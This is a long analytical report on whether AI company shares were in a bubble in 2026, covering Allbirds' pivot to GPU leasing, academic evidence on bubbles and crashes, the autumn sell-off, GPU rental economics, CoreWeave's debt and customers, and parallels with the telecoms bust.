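Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In April 2025, they charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, with fraud, and the SEC also sued. They alleged that the founder raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

All these cases concern claims about what a product could already do, which investigators can check. Claims about a planned compute business are harder to challenge because a company can miss its targets without having lied.

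## Do these rebrandings show that AI is overvalued?

When Allbirds became Smartbird in June, Dellinger (2026), in *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*, recalled the iced-tea company that had added "Blockchain" to its name and concluded that AI hype had reached the same stage. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026) had already linked the April jump to a "speculative mania around AI". From there it is a short step to the view that AI companies in general are overvalued and due for a crash. That argument has four premises:

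1. The share price of a company like Allbirds rose by more than its new business could be worth.
2. Whatever lifted the prices of these very small companies has also lifted the prices of large AI companies.
3. If AI shares are overpriced, companies are building too many data centres.
4. Episodes like these happen near the top of a market.

The evidence about Allbirds' own share price is strong, but it gives much weaker support to claims that Nvidia is overvalued, that AI construction is excessive, or that one strange day in April signaled a market peak.

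### What Allbirds' new business could be worth

Allbirds' market value rose by $127 million on 15 April. By the end of June, its only compute business was the lease to QumulusAI, which should bring in about $3.7 million over three years for servers that cost $2.8 million. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year would value those payments at about $3.1 million today. The lease therefore added roughly $0.3 million to the company's value, before the cost of any staff. Allbirds would have needed more than 400 such leases, and over $1 billion of GPUs, to justify its gain that day.

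Even if buyers were paying for a chance of something much bigger than one lease, the certainty of becoming another QumulusAI would not have justified the $127 million. QumulusAI is a fair example of moderate success, and the whole company was worth about $103 million in November. Allbirds' shareholders would also have had to share the proceeds with whoever paid for the GPUs.

QumulusAI's shares once traded at more than twelve times their November price. An investor who used that high as a benchmark would have needed only about a one-in-ten chance of matching it to justify buying. But this reasoning uses one AI company's share price to justify another's, so it fails if the same enthusiasm raised both.

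A better defence is that a high share price is useful because the company can sell new shares at that price. Allbirds did so, and raised about $9 million more than the same shares would have brought at the old price. A buyer who foresaw this could reasonably have paid perhaps $1 more per share, but the price rose by $14.50.

The premise holds for Allbirds, but not necessarily for every company that has moved into AI compute. Core Scientific, for example, had contracts with CoreWeave worth $10.2 billion over 12 years, and an investor would have to value those contracts before deciding whether Core Scientific's shares were too expensive.

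### From tiny companies to large ones

Investor sentiment is unjustified optimism or pessimism about shares. In *Investor Sentiment and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler (2006) built an index from six signs of enthusiasm, including the number of companies listing their shares and how far those shares rose on their first day. They then compared how different kinds of American companies performed after the index had been high or low.

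Shares in small, young, volatile and unprofitable companies did worse than other shares after periods of high investor sentiment, and better after periods of low sentiment. Baker and Wurgler suggest that this happens because investors can justify almost any valuation for a company with no profits, and because sceptics find it costly and risky to bet against such a company's shares.

Allbirds was small, volatile and unprofitable, so the jump in its share price is a believable sign that sentiment about AI was high in April, though it doesn't show how high. The jump is also a poor guide to Nvidia's valuation because, according to the same research, sentiment affects large, profitable companies least.

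Nvidia is a far larger company than Allbirds. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a profit of $65.3 billion last quarter and earnings of $2.70 a share, which imply that Nvidia has about 24 billion shares. Allbirds had 8.8 million. A few million dollars of buying could push up Allbirds' share price, perhaps with help from short sellers buying shares to close their positions. The same amount would not visibly move Nvidia's price, and investors who want to bet against Nvidia can easily borrow its shares.

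None of this shows that large AI companies are fairly priced. Professional investors can overestimate how long a company's sales will keep doubling, and if thousands of them do, even a company with 24 billion shares will be overpriced. That would be a different mistake from the one Allbirds' buyers made, and showing that investors are making it would require separate evidence.

Companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius have real customers and far more shares than Allbirds, but their future profits are much less certain than Nvidia's. Baker and Wurgler's findings therefore suggest that sentiment affects their prices more than Nvidia's. If Allbirds' jump is evidence about any sizeable companies, it is probably about these.

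### Are companies building too much?

Demand for AI chips grew quickly throughout 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its financial year, $96.2 billion in the second and $115.8 billion in the third. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of third-quarter revenue, 110% more than a year earlier. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the fourth quarter.

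These figures show that the boom involves real purchases, unlike Long Blockchain's plans. They don't prove that there is no bubble, although people often cite them as proof. Nvidia's customers are mostly the companies that build and fill data centres, so its revenue measures how much they are building. If they were building too much, its revenue would stay high until they stopped.

A better measure is what the final users of AI pay. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That equals only about six weeks of Nvidia's data centre sales. The comparison is a little unfair, because other laboratories also have revenue, the largest technology companies use many GPUs in their own products, and chips bought this year will still generate revenue next year. Even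 so, data centres on this scale will pay for themselves only if users' spending keeps growing fast. However, OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

Lenders increasingly fund the construction. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to cover the difference. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. The bank also cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

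This is a serious reason to worry about overbuilding, but a hyperscaler that pays with cash and loans could build too much even if its shares were cheap. Overpriced shares also don't always lead to construction. After Allbirds' shares jumped in April, the company bought about $2.8 million of servers, roughly equal to three and a half minutes of revenue for Nvidia's data centre business.

Compute seems to have been scarce in 2026. Allbirds and QumulusAI both had an interest in describing strong demand, but Nvidia's strong sales also suggest it. A shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand for data centres that will open in 2028 or 2029. Croucher raises the possibility that newer models will need less compute than developers have planned for. In that case, many data centres could lose money even if AI succeeds.

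### Do name changes come near the top?

The three best-known cases look suggestive side by side.

| Episode | When it happened | Market peak | Distance from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com names studied by Cooper and colleagues | June 1998 to July 1999 | Nasdaq, March 2000 | Between about 21 and eight months before |
| Long Blockchain | 21 December 2017 | Bitcoin, 17 December 2017 | Four days after |
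| Allbirds' move into AI | 15 April 2026 | Nasdaq record, October 2026 | About six months before |

Dot-com name changes were a poor guide to when to sell. Lee's sample of companies that added ".com" begins in 1995, five years before the peak. Even in March 1999, when the fashion was well established, software shares had another 59% to gain over the next 11 months. By March 2001 they had fallen to 36% below their March 1999 level. Someone who sold in March 1999 because of the name changes would have avoided that loss, but would first have missed almost a year of large gains.

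The Allbirds date may not belong in the table. October's record is the Nasdaq's highest point so far, but the index could pass it next year, and a record only counts as a peak once prices have stayed below it for a long time.

Whether a rebranding came near a market peak also depends on which market one chooses. Long Blockchain's announcement came within days of bitcoin's peak, but American shares rose to new records in 2018. Allbirds trades on Nasdaq and joined the AI industry, so one could compare its announcement with the Nasdaq index, chipmakers or neoclouds, and each may have peaked on a different day. Almost any episode will fit if one is free enough to choose the market and decide what counts as "near".

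Even if we ignore all this and count three successes out of three, that record is compatible with a pattern that fails more often than it works. If only 37% of such episodes came shortly before a peak, three in a row would still do so about one time in twenty. The sample is also biased, because people mainly remember foolish name changes that were followed by a crash.

Ferris studied the 1983–1985 fashion for technical-sounding company names, which people have mostly forgotten. During those years, no American industry's shares crossed the threshold of doubling relative to the market over two years, so the fashion came without a boom on the dot-com scale.

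Name changes are probably a sign of investor enthusiasm, since managers choose fashionable names when they expect a reward. But such enthusiasm can last for years, and the name changes don't show how much longer it will.

### How often sharp price rises end in crashes

*Bubbles for Fama* (2018) offers much better evidence on timing, because Greenwood, Shleifer and You collected every large price rise before checking what came next. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance.

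The researchers divided American shares into 48 industries and searched the period from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and beyond the market's return. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. They counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell at least 40% from any point within the next two years.

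They found 40 such rises, and 21 of them ended in crashes. The table shows how the risk changed when they used other thresholds.

| Rise over two years | Number of rises | Followed by a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | – | 14% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% |

Fama was right about average returns, however. In the two years after rising 100%, the average industry did about as well as the market. The 19 industries that avoided a crash gained 46% on average, which made up for the losses in the others. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

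Even when a crash came, its timing was hard to predict. Prices peaked on average six months after the industry first passed the 100% mark, and rose another 30% in the meantime, so a short seller who had correctly spotted the bubble would have faced heavy losses first. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry then lost at least a fifth of its value in a single month.

Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything distinguished the rises that crashed from those that didn't.

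| Feature at the time of the rise | Ended in a crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had recently listed or issued at least 5% more shares | 34% | 22% |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |
| Trading volume rank | 67 | 70 |

Volatility is how much a share's price moves from day to day, and the ranks compare the industry with all other shares on a scale from 0 to 100. Acceleration is the two-year return minus the first year's return. If a share rises from $100 to $110 in the first year and to $200 in the second, its acceleration is 100 − 10, or 90 percentage points. If it instead reaches $160 in the first year, its acceleration is 40 points. Crashes were also more common when younger companies' shares had risen most.

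The differences in sales growth and trading volume were too small to distinguish from chance. All these industries, including the ones about to collapse, were growing quickly and attracting a lot of trading. This weakens the argument that Nvidia's growth makes a crash unlikely.

Share issuance is a plausible warning sign because companies like to sell shares when they think the price is high, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers tested 11 features. If none of them mattered and all were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would look significant. A strict correction for this requires a t-statistic of about 3.01, compared with 2.99 for acceleration and 2.17 for issuance. In a second sample of 107 rises in 31 countries, 53 of which ended in crashes, the difference in issuance was not significant. The evidence for the features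 as a group is stronger, because the researchers firmly rejected the hypothesis that crashes and non-crashes had looked alike beforehand. However, several rises in the first sample belonged to the same boom, including four industries from the dot-com years, so it contained fewer than 40 independent events.

### What this implies for AI shares

If AI shares have doubled relative to the market within two years, then judging by history, the chance of a 40% fall in the following two years is about 50%. That is nearly four times the usual risk, but it doesn't mean that the average investor should expect to lose money.

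Deciding whether AI shares qualify is difficult because AI is not one of the 48 industries, and its companies are spread across chips, software, electrical equipment and others. AI companies also make up a large part of the market they would have to beat. Suppose they account for 40% of the market's value and their shares double while everything else stays flat. The market then rises 40%, so AI shares beat it by only 60 percentage points, which is below the threshold. They would have to rise by 167% to pass it.

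The evidence from share issuance is mixed. Anthropic has just completed the largest stock market listing ever, and OpenAI may list its shares next year. Nvidia, by contrast, returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

A rise in the proportion of AI companies selling new shares would be a more useful warning than one company's 582% gain. Companies like Allbirds matter to this measure because it counts companies rather than dollars. Smartbird increased its number of shares by about 35% after April, so it would count as an issuer and have the same weight as Nvidia.

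Greenwood and colleagues measure a company's age from its first appearance in the stock market records, so their measure would not count the rebranded companies as young. Allbirds, which listed in 2021, would count as older than Anthropic, although Allbirds began its AI business this year.

### The fall in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply soon after the Nasdaq's October record. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4% on 5 November after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq closed at 24,315, about 12% below its record.

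Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since 2020. Croucher puts the loss at more than $4 trillion. Nvidia fell 23% that week, although it had just announced that its revenue had doubled. Its fall was partly due to turmoil over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had left earlier in the month and returned the following Monday.

On 25 November the Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, was briefly 20% below its record close. The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) lists doubts about the returns on debt-funded AI spending, fear of regulation after the Democrats' election victory, new American tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates. Dell, which sells AI servers, fell 7% even though it had raised its revenue and profit forecasts. Investors apparently worried more about how long Dell's orders would continue than about its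 current orders.

Prices recovered somewhat, then fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links the wider fall in AI shares to the news that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. CoreWeave, Nebius and the data centre company IREN all dropped. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, almost exactly the same as a month earlier.

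A fall of this size is not proof that AI shares had been in a bubble, because some of the causes would lower the value of a perfectly sensible investment. Interest rates are the clearest example. If a share will pay $5 next year and the payment will grow by 6% a year for ever, its value is:

value = 5 / (required return − 0.06)

At a required return of 10%, the share is worth $125. If interest rates rise and buyers require 11%, it is worth $100, or 20% less, even though the company has not changed and its shareholders have not been foolish. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was about 5% in early December, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates again within days.

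New limits on data centres would also reduce the profits investors could reasonably expect. Huang's departure was mainly a problem for Nvidia. Of the causes investors named, OpenAI's disappointing revenue bears most directly on whether AI shares had been too expensive, because it depends on how much people will pay for AI. However, two months of flat revenue at one company is weak evidence.

The Nasdaq's fall was also well short of a crash by Greenwood and colleagues' definition, which would require the index to drop below 17,000. Shares in some AI companies had fallen much further.

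### The debate over an AI bubble

Central banks have focused on what would happen if optimism about AI faded. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' share prices looked stretched. In its November 2026 review, the ECB warned that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. That makes its warning harder to dismiss than most warnings about a bubble.

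The best reply comes partly from the ECB itself, which acknowledged that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations. The hyperscalers can also spend less, and Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners argues that a slowdown would leave them with more cash and make the boom last longer. That may be right for the hyperscalers, but buying fewer chips would reduce revenue for Nvidia and its suppliers and could bring down their share prices.

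Chris Brigati of the investment firm SWBC sees little reason for AI shares to recover until there is evidence that the spending will produce the profits investors expect. That is reasonable, but such evidence is hard to provide in the middle of any large construction project. Railways and power stations also cost a great deal before they earned anything, and investors who wait for proof will usually pay more for the shares.

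The technology analyst Dan Ives disagrees, calling the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and arguing that investors were underestimating an industrial revolution that was just beginning. He has a point about the panic, since so much unrelated bad news arrived that month. But the shares could be too expensive even if he is right about the technology. The internet changed the world roughly as its admirers had predicted in 1999, but people who bought software shares that December lost most of their money.

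Adam Sarhan, who runs the financial site MarketTerminal.com, told AFP that the market had questioned the AI boom before, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). AI shares had recovered from earlier scares to reach October's record, but this offers only limited reassurance, because prices that end in a crash often keep rising for months after they first look excessive. The boom may just not have ended yet.

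Both sides cite the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Croucher points to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on how the industry's spending soared and a wave of bankruptcies followed. Demand for the networks eventually caught up, but by then many of the companies that had built them were gone. If AI follows the same course, it could prove useful even as neoclouds' shareholders and lenders lose money.

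Wang and Chen's view, that AI is a real revolution with bubbles in some parts, fits the evidence better than a single verdict on the whole industry. It explains how Allbirds could be absurdly priced in April while Nvidia earned tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Its weakness is that the parts are connected. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers and backed loans for their data centres, so trouble among the weaker companies could reduce the strongest one's profits. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. That should make its finances safer, but it may leave some of those customers unable to afford its chips.

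## What a correction would do to the supply of computing power

A correction, meaning a large fall in AI share prices together with harder terms for borrowing and raising money, would mainly affect chips that companies plan to buy but have not yet paid for. Existing GPUs can keep running even if their owner fails. If a company that owns 10,000 of them goes bankrupt, its lenders or a court will sell the chips, and the buyer can rent them out again, often from the same building.

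Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and companies plan to add 100 more next year. If a correction halves their orders, supply will reach 150 units instead of 200. Users will have 50% more compute than before, but 25% less than they had planned on. Whether that amounts to a shortage depends on how much the correction also reduces demand.

### How much the rebranded companies hold

Smartbird and companies like it could all fail without any visible effect on world supply. Of the companies described earlier, RUM Group has the most GPUs, having gained about 22,000 from Northern Data. QumulusAI had 3,088 at the end of June. Corvex's contracts, worth $22 million a year, would pay for about 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Smartbird's $2.8 million of servers probably contain fewer than 100, and QumulusAI may already count those as its own. The total is roughly 26,000.

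Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. If each GPU counts as one H100, these companies' 26,000 GPUs are less than 0.2% of that total. Some of their chips are faster than an H100, but counting every GPU as two H100s raises the share only to about a third of 1%, and the world total has grown since January. Without RUM Group, which bought a provider that was already running, the unweighted share is about 0.03%. The list of companies is surely incomplete, but reaching 1% would take about 40 more companies the size of QumulusAI.

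The large neoclouds matter far more to supply. CoreWeave had over 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of power in use at the end of September, according to Global Data Center Hub, more than 200 times QumulusAI's 8 MW. CoreWeave buys most of its chips with borrowed money, so its ability to keep buying depends on what a GPU earns compared with what it costs to own.

### What a GPU has to earn

The break-even rent is the hourly price at which a GPU just pays for itself. If C is the purchase cost, r the interest rate and n the useful life in years, a loan for the whole cost requires this payment each year:

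yearly payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Adding a year's running costs and dividing by the hours that customers actually rent gives the break-even rent, where u is the share of hours rented:

break-even rent = (yearly payment + running costs) / (8,760 × u)

A hypothetical GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, lasts five years and is worth nothing afterwards. Its owner borrows at 8% and rents it out 80% of the time. Including cooling, it draws 2 kilowatts, which costs about $1,400 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Building space might cost $2,800 a year, based on what CoreWeave pays Core Scientific per megawatt, and $1,000 a year could cover staff and repairs. These round figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular company.

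The owner then pays $12,523 a year on the loan and $5,200 a year in running costs. Customers rent 7,008 hours a year, so the owner needs $2.53 an hour to cover both.

| What changes | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing (8% interest, five years, 80% rented) | $2.53 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $2.73 |
| Interest rises to 12% | $2.72 |
| Interest rises to 15% | $2.87 |
| Customers rent only 60% of hours | $3.37 |
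| The chip lasts six years | $2.29 |
| The chip lasts three years | $3.51 |
| The chip lasts three years and interest is 15% | $3.87 |

Losing two years of useful life adds almost three times as much to the owner's hourly cost as nearly doubling the interest rate. The example also assumes a constant rent, which makes the owner's position look better than it is. Rents usually fall as better chips arrive, so an owner needs more than the break-even rent at first to make up for lower rents later.

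Once the owner has bought the GPU, the purchase price no longer affects whether to keep it running. Running it costs 74 cents an hour in this example, so any rent above that leaves the owner better off than switching it off. An owner who gets $1.50 an hour can't repay the loan but should still keep the GPU running, and so should a lender that has seized it.

Bankruptcy can make rents fall further. If a new owner buys the used GPU for $15,000 and expects three more years from it, they need only $1.57 an hour. Competitors with newer loans then have to match a price at which they lose money. At that rent, nobody will pay $50,000 for a new GPU unless it does much more work per hour, so orders fall, which can mean less new compute in two years.

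### Rents and the argument over depreciation

Rents were high in 2026. QumulusAI expected each megawatt in use to bring in $16 million to $20 million a year, which is about $3.65 to $4.57 an hour per GPU if each GPU uses 2 kilowatts. Rents would have to fall 31% from $3.65 before the owner in the example stopped breaking even, and about 80% before it made sense to switch the GPU off.

CoreWeave's prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to management's remarks reported by Global Data Center Hub. Older GPUs, from the Ampere and Hopper generations that Nvidia launched in 2020 and 2022, cost 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. CoreWeave's increases are hard to check because it does not publish a price index, and the company benefits from telling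 investors about them.

This matters to a dispute over how quickly companies should depreciate their chips. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Nebius has used four, and Amazon shortened its period for some servers from six years to five in 2025. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were overstating their profits because AI chips are useful for only two or three years.

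The choice of depreciation period makes a large difference to CoreWeave. It owned an average of about $24 billion of technology equipment in the first three months of 2026. Depreciation over six years comes to about $1 billion a quarter, close to the $1.1 billion that CoreWeave (2026) reported for all its property and equipment. Over four years, it would be about $1.5 billion a quarter. The extra half a billion is more than twice CoreWeave's operating profit in the third quarter, when it had even more equipment.

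Rents for older chips support CoreWeave so far. The first Ampere GPUs are now six years old, and customers are paying more for them, but only because new chips are scarce. Old GPUs use more electricity for the same work, so customers will drop them first when newer ones become available. H100 rents fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to around $2 in late 2025 as supply grew, without any crash. Six years is a reasonable estimate of how long a GPU can run, but rents during the 2026 shortage are poor evidence of how long it can earn money.

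### CoreWeave's debt

CoreWeave owed $25.1 billion at the end of March 2026. By the end of September it owed about $46.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. The March accounts detail each loan.

| Type of debt at 31 March 2026 | Owed | Interest rate | Final repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans for GPUs, drawn in stages | $11.8 billion | 7% to 15% | 2028 to 2032 |
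| Credit for equipment and software | $5.0 billion | 10% | 2026 to 2030 |
| Senior notes (ordinary bonds) | $3.8 billion | 10% | 2030 and 2031 |
| Convertible notes | $2.8 billion | 2% to 7% | 2026 and 2031 |
| Revolving credit | $1.5 billion | 6% | 2029 |
| Other | $0.3 billion | 12% | 2029 |

CoreWeave had to repay $11.7 billion of this by the end of 2027, but most of its large loans and bonds mature in 2030 or later. It repays many of the GPU loans gradually from customers' payments, and the balance on one fell by $612 million in the first quarter. CoreWeave is therefore more likely to struggle to cover monthly instalments because customers pay too little or too late than to face a sudden crisis when a single huge loan falls due.

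CoreWeave already spends a large part of its revenue on interest. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $3.66 billion and paid $846 million in interest, about four times its operating profit of $207 million. An increase in interest rates would mostly affect new loans, and CoreWeave needs many of them. Its existing debt is less exposed because many of the rates are fixed and one loan agreement requires the company to hedge at least 95% of its floating-rate borrowing.

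CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more cash in the quarter than its operations brought in. Cutting its equipment orders would close most of that gap but might not leave much to repay debt. Operations brought in just under $2.0 billion, and they would have used cash without customers' advance payments. However, customers owed CoreWeave $1.7 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start, so operating cash flow should recover some when they pay.

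### Contracts and the customers behind them

CoreWeave's main protection is that customers with long-term commitments provided 98% of its revenue in early 2026. If market rents halve, these customers still owe the price they agreed to. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, 2.8 times its debt.

Much of this revenue depends on equipment that CoreWeave has yet to install. It had contracts for more than 4.6 GW of power but was using just over 1.7 GW. Equipping the remaining 2.9 GW would cost more than $70 billion at the prices in the break-even example, well above CoreWeave's total debt. A correction that stopped CoreWeave from borrowing would leave the 1.7 GW running and delay the rest.

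CoreWeave also depends on a few large customers. The largest provided 72% of its revenue in early 2025 and 45% a year later. By the September quarter, the largest customer provided 30% of revenue at CoreWeave and 33% at Nebius, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* states that no customer accounted for more than 35% of the company's future revenue at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier.

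This makes CoreWeave less dependent on one company's decisions, but several customers can get into financial trouble at the same time. Meta, which promised up to $14.2 billion through 2031 according to the excerpts in *Wiki/Primary documents*, can pay from advertising profits. Start-ups and laboratories that rely on investors would struggle to raise money in a correction, just as GPU rents were falling. If a customer paying $3 an hour fails when the market rent is $1.50, CoreWeave loses half its revenue from those GPUs even if it finds a new customer the next day. A customer that could pay might also threaten to leave unless CoreWeave lowered its price.

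CoreWeave has matched its GPU loans to its customer contracts fairly well, since both typically last about five years. Its building leases are longer. Those running at the end of March had an average of 11 years left and would cost $17.0 billion in total. CoreWeave had also signed leases worth about $60 billion for buildings it had not yet started using. These leases do not appear as debt in its accounts, but CoreWeave will still owe rent on them after its first customers' contracts have ended.

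### What lenders can take

An $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave arranged in March 2026 shows how lending against GPUs works. CoreWeave set up a subsidiary to borrow the money and own the equipment. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets. If the subsidiary can't pay, the lenders can take it over, but with limited exceptions they can't pursue the parent company for the rest of the debt.

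Lenders would normally prefer to keep the GPUs where they are. A running cluster with a customer under contract is worth far more than a warehouse of used servers, and moving thousands of GPUs takes time and breaks some of them. The lenders would also need the building's owner to cooperate. A landlord who is owed rent has some bargaining power but no use for an empty data centre.

Most of CoreWeave's other lenders have a wider claim, on the company itself, which covered $41.6 billion of its debt at the end of September. Ordinary bondholders could still lose most of their money, even if every GPU kept running, because lenders with GPUs as security are repaid first from those GPUs and the bondholders share what remains.

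The March loan also shows how a correction could reduce future supply. CoreWeave had drawn only $1.3 billion of the $8.5 billion by the end of that month, and could draw the rest until June 2027 as it installed equipment. How much it can draw depends partly on whether the expected income covers the repayments. If a customer dropped out before installation, the lenders could refuse the money for that project even if no one had defaulted.

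### Comparison with the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s telecoms companies expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did, and borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for it. According to a widely quoted estimate from 2002, less than 3% of American fibre was in use.

That figure overstates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so a company sensibly lays many more strands than it needs at first. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each strand, which increased supply without more digging. But the surplus was still enormous, and prices on busy long-distance routes fell by around 90% within a few years.

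Companies with cash then bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build. Global Crossing, which had laid cables across the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. The Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for Tyco's undersea network, which had cost billions. Level 3, an American network owner that survived the crash, bought several weaker rivals and eventually Global Crossing itself. The cables stayed in use under their new owners, and cheap capacity later helped online video spread.

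The comparison with fibre works for who owns AI compute, but much less well for how long the compute keeps its value. A strand of fibre can carry traffic for decades if its owner replaces the electronics at each end, so traffic had time to catch up with capacity. A GPU bought in 2026 may have little value by 2032. If demand for AI took ten years to recover, most of today's chips would be scrap by then.

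Buildings and power connections are more like fibre, because a building with working power and cooling can hold several generations of chips. An investor who bought empty data centres after a crash might wait for demand to return, as the buyers of fibre did. But CoreWeave owns few such assets. It rents most of its buildings, and in March it had $26.6 billion of technology equipment and $3.9 billion of data centre equipment and improvements. The owners of land and power, including some former bitcoin miners, hold more of the assets that would last.

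The other difference, which favours AI, is that customers were paying rising prices even for old GPUs in autumn 2026, whereas most of the fibre had no users in 2002. There is no surplus of installed GPUs yet, but one could appear if the new capacity comes online just as AI companies cut their spending.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Well-funded buyers would gain most, because they could buy running clusters, half-finished sites and scarce power connections from owners who had to sell. The largest technology companies are the obvious candidates, though perhaps less so than a year ago, since most of the American ones now spend more cash than they bring in. After the telecoms crash, buyers in Singapore and India that had stayed out of the American boom got some of the best bargains. Investors from outside the AI industry could similarly buy the chips this time.

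Small users would gain if rents fell, particularly start-ups, universities and others who rent by the hour. The gain would probably be uneven. Someone would have to provide software, security and support before a cluster built for one large customer could be rented to thousands of small ones. Anyone who had signed a three-year contract at 2026 prices would keep paying them while competitors paid less.

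Shareholders in neoclouds would lose first, followed by unsecured lenders. Customers who have paid in advance could lose too. CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits in the three months from November. Such payments help a provider rely less on banks, but if it goes bankrupt before delivering, its customers may have to join the other creditors to get their money back.

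Chipmakers would lose orders, and used GPUs would compete with their new ones. Nvidia has also become more involved in financing AI infrastructure. Fortune reported in August that the company planned to mobilise $500 billion for it with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. Such a plan could keep construction going when banks become cautious. It would also spread the losses to people who may not know they have lent money to data centres, because firms like these invest on behalf of pension funds and insurers.

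### The evidence from autumn 2026

By early December, investors had become much more cautious about CoreWeave, but there was little sign that this had reduced supply.

CoreWeave's shares cost about $56.60 around 13 November, according to InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis*. That was above the $40 at which the company listed them in March 2025, but far below the $187 they briefly reached that June. The lower price makes it harder to pay for equipment by selling new shares. During the third quarter, CoreWeave set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them at $56.60 would raise about $2.0 billion, compared with $6.5 billion at $187. The $2.0 billion is roughly a fifth of what CoreWeave spent on equipment in that quarter.

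The interest rates on CoreWeave's secured and unsecured debt diverged sharply. In the second quarter the company raised more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and convertible bonds, according to *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. In November its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". Dina reports that CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on a new loan backed by customer contracts, about half the yield on its junk bonds. This implies that those bonds were yielding about 14% or 15%, compared with the 10% that CoreWeave was paying on its senior notes in March.

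The rate on the new loan was barely higher than the 7% on the GPU loan from March. Lenders still seemed willing to finance chips that a reliable customer had promised to use, but had become much more reluctant to rely on CoreWeave's general ability to pay. If this continues, projects with strong customers will go ahead, while a company like Smartbird, with one small customer and no credit record in the business, will struggle to borrow at all.

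CoreWeave's building plans had not shrunk either. It invested $14.5 billion in the third quarter, more than the $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion it had forecast, because it brought some deliveries forward. Its contracted future revenue rose by about $28 billion, but it left its year-end target for power in use unchanged at just over 1.85 GW. Power seems to have limited its growth more than money did. If so, a modest cut in chip orders would have little effect on how much compute it could switch on in the next few months.

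These results cover the period up to September, and the company presented them on 10 November, before the worst week for AI shares. Companies ordered and financed the data centres opening this winter a year or more ago. If lenders did become stricter in November, the effect on supply would appear mainly in 2027 and 2028, and rents might show no sign of it before then. Rents could even rise for a while if companies cancelled new capacity faster than their customers reduced demand.

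## What a correction would do to AI laboratories' finances

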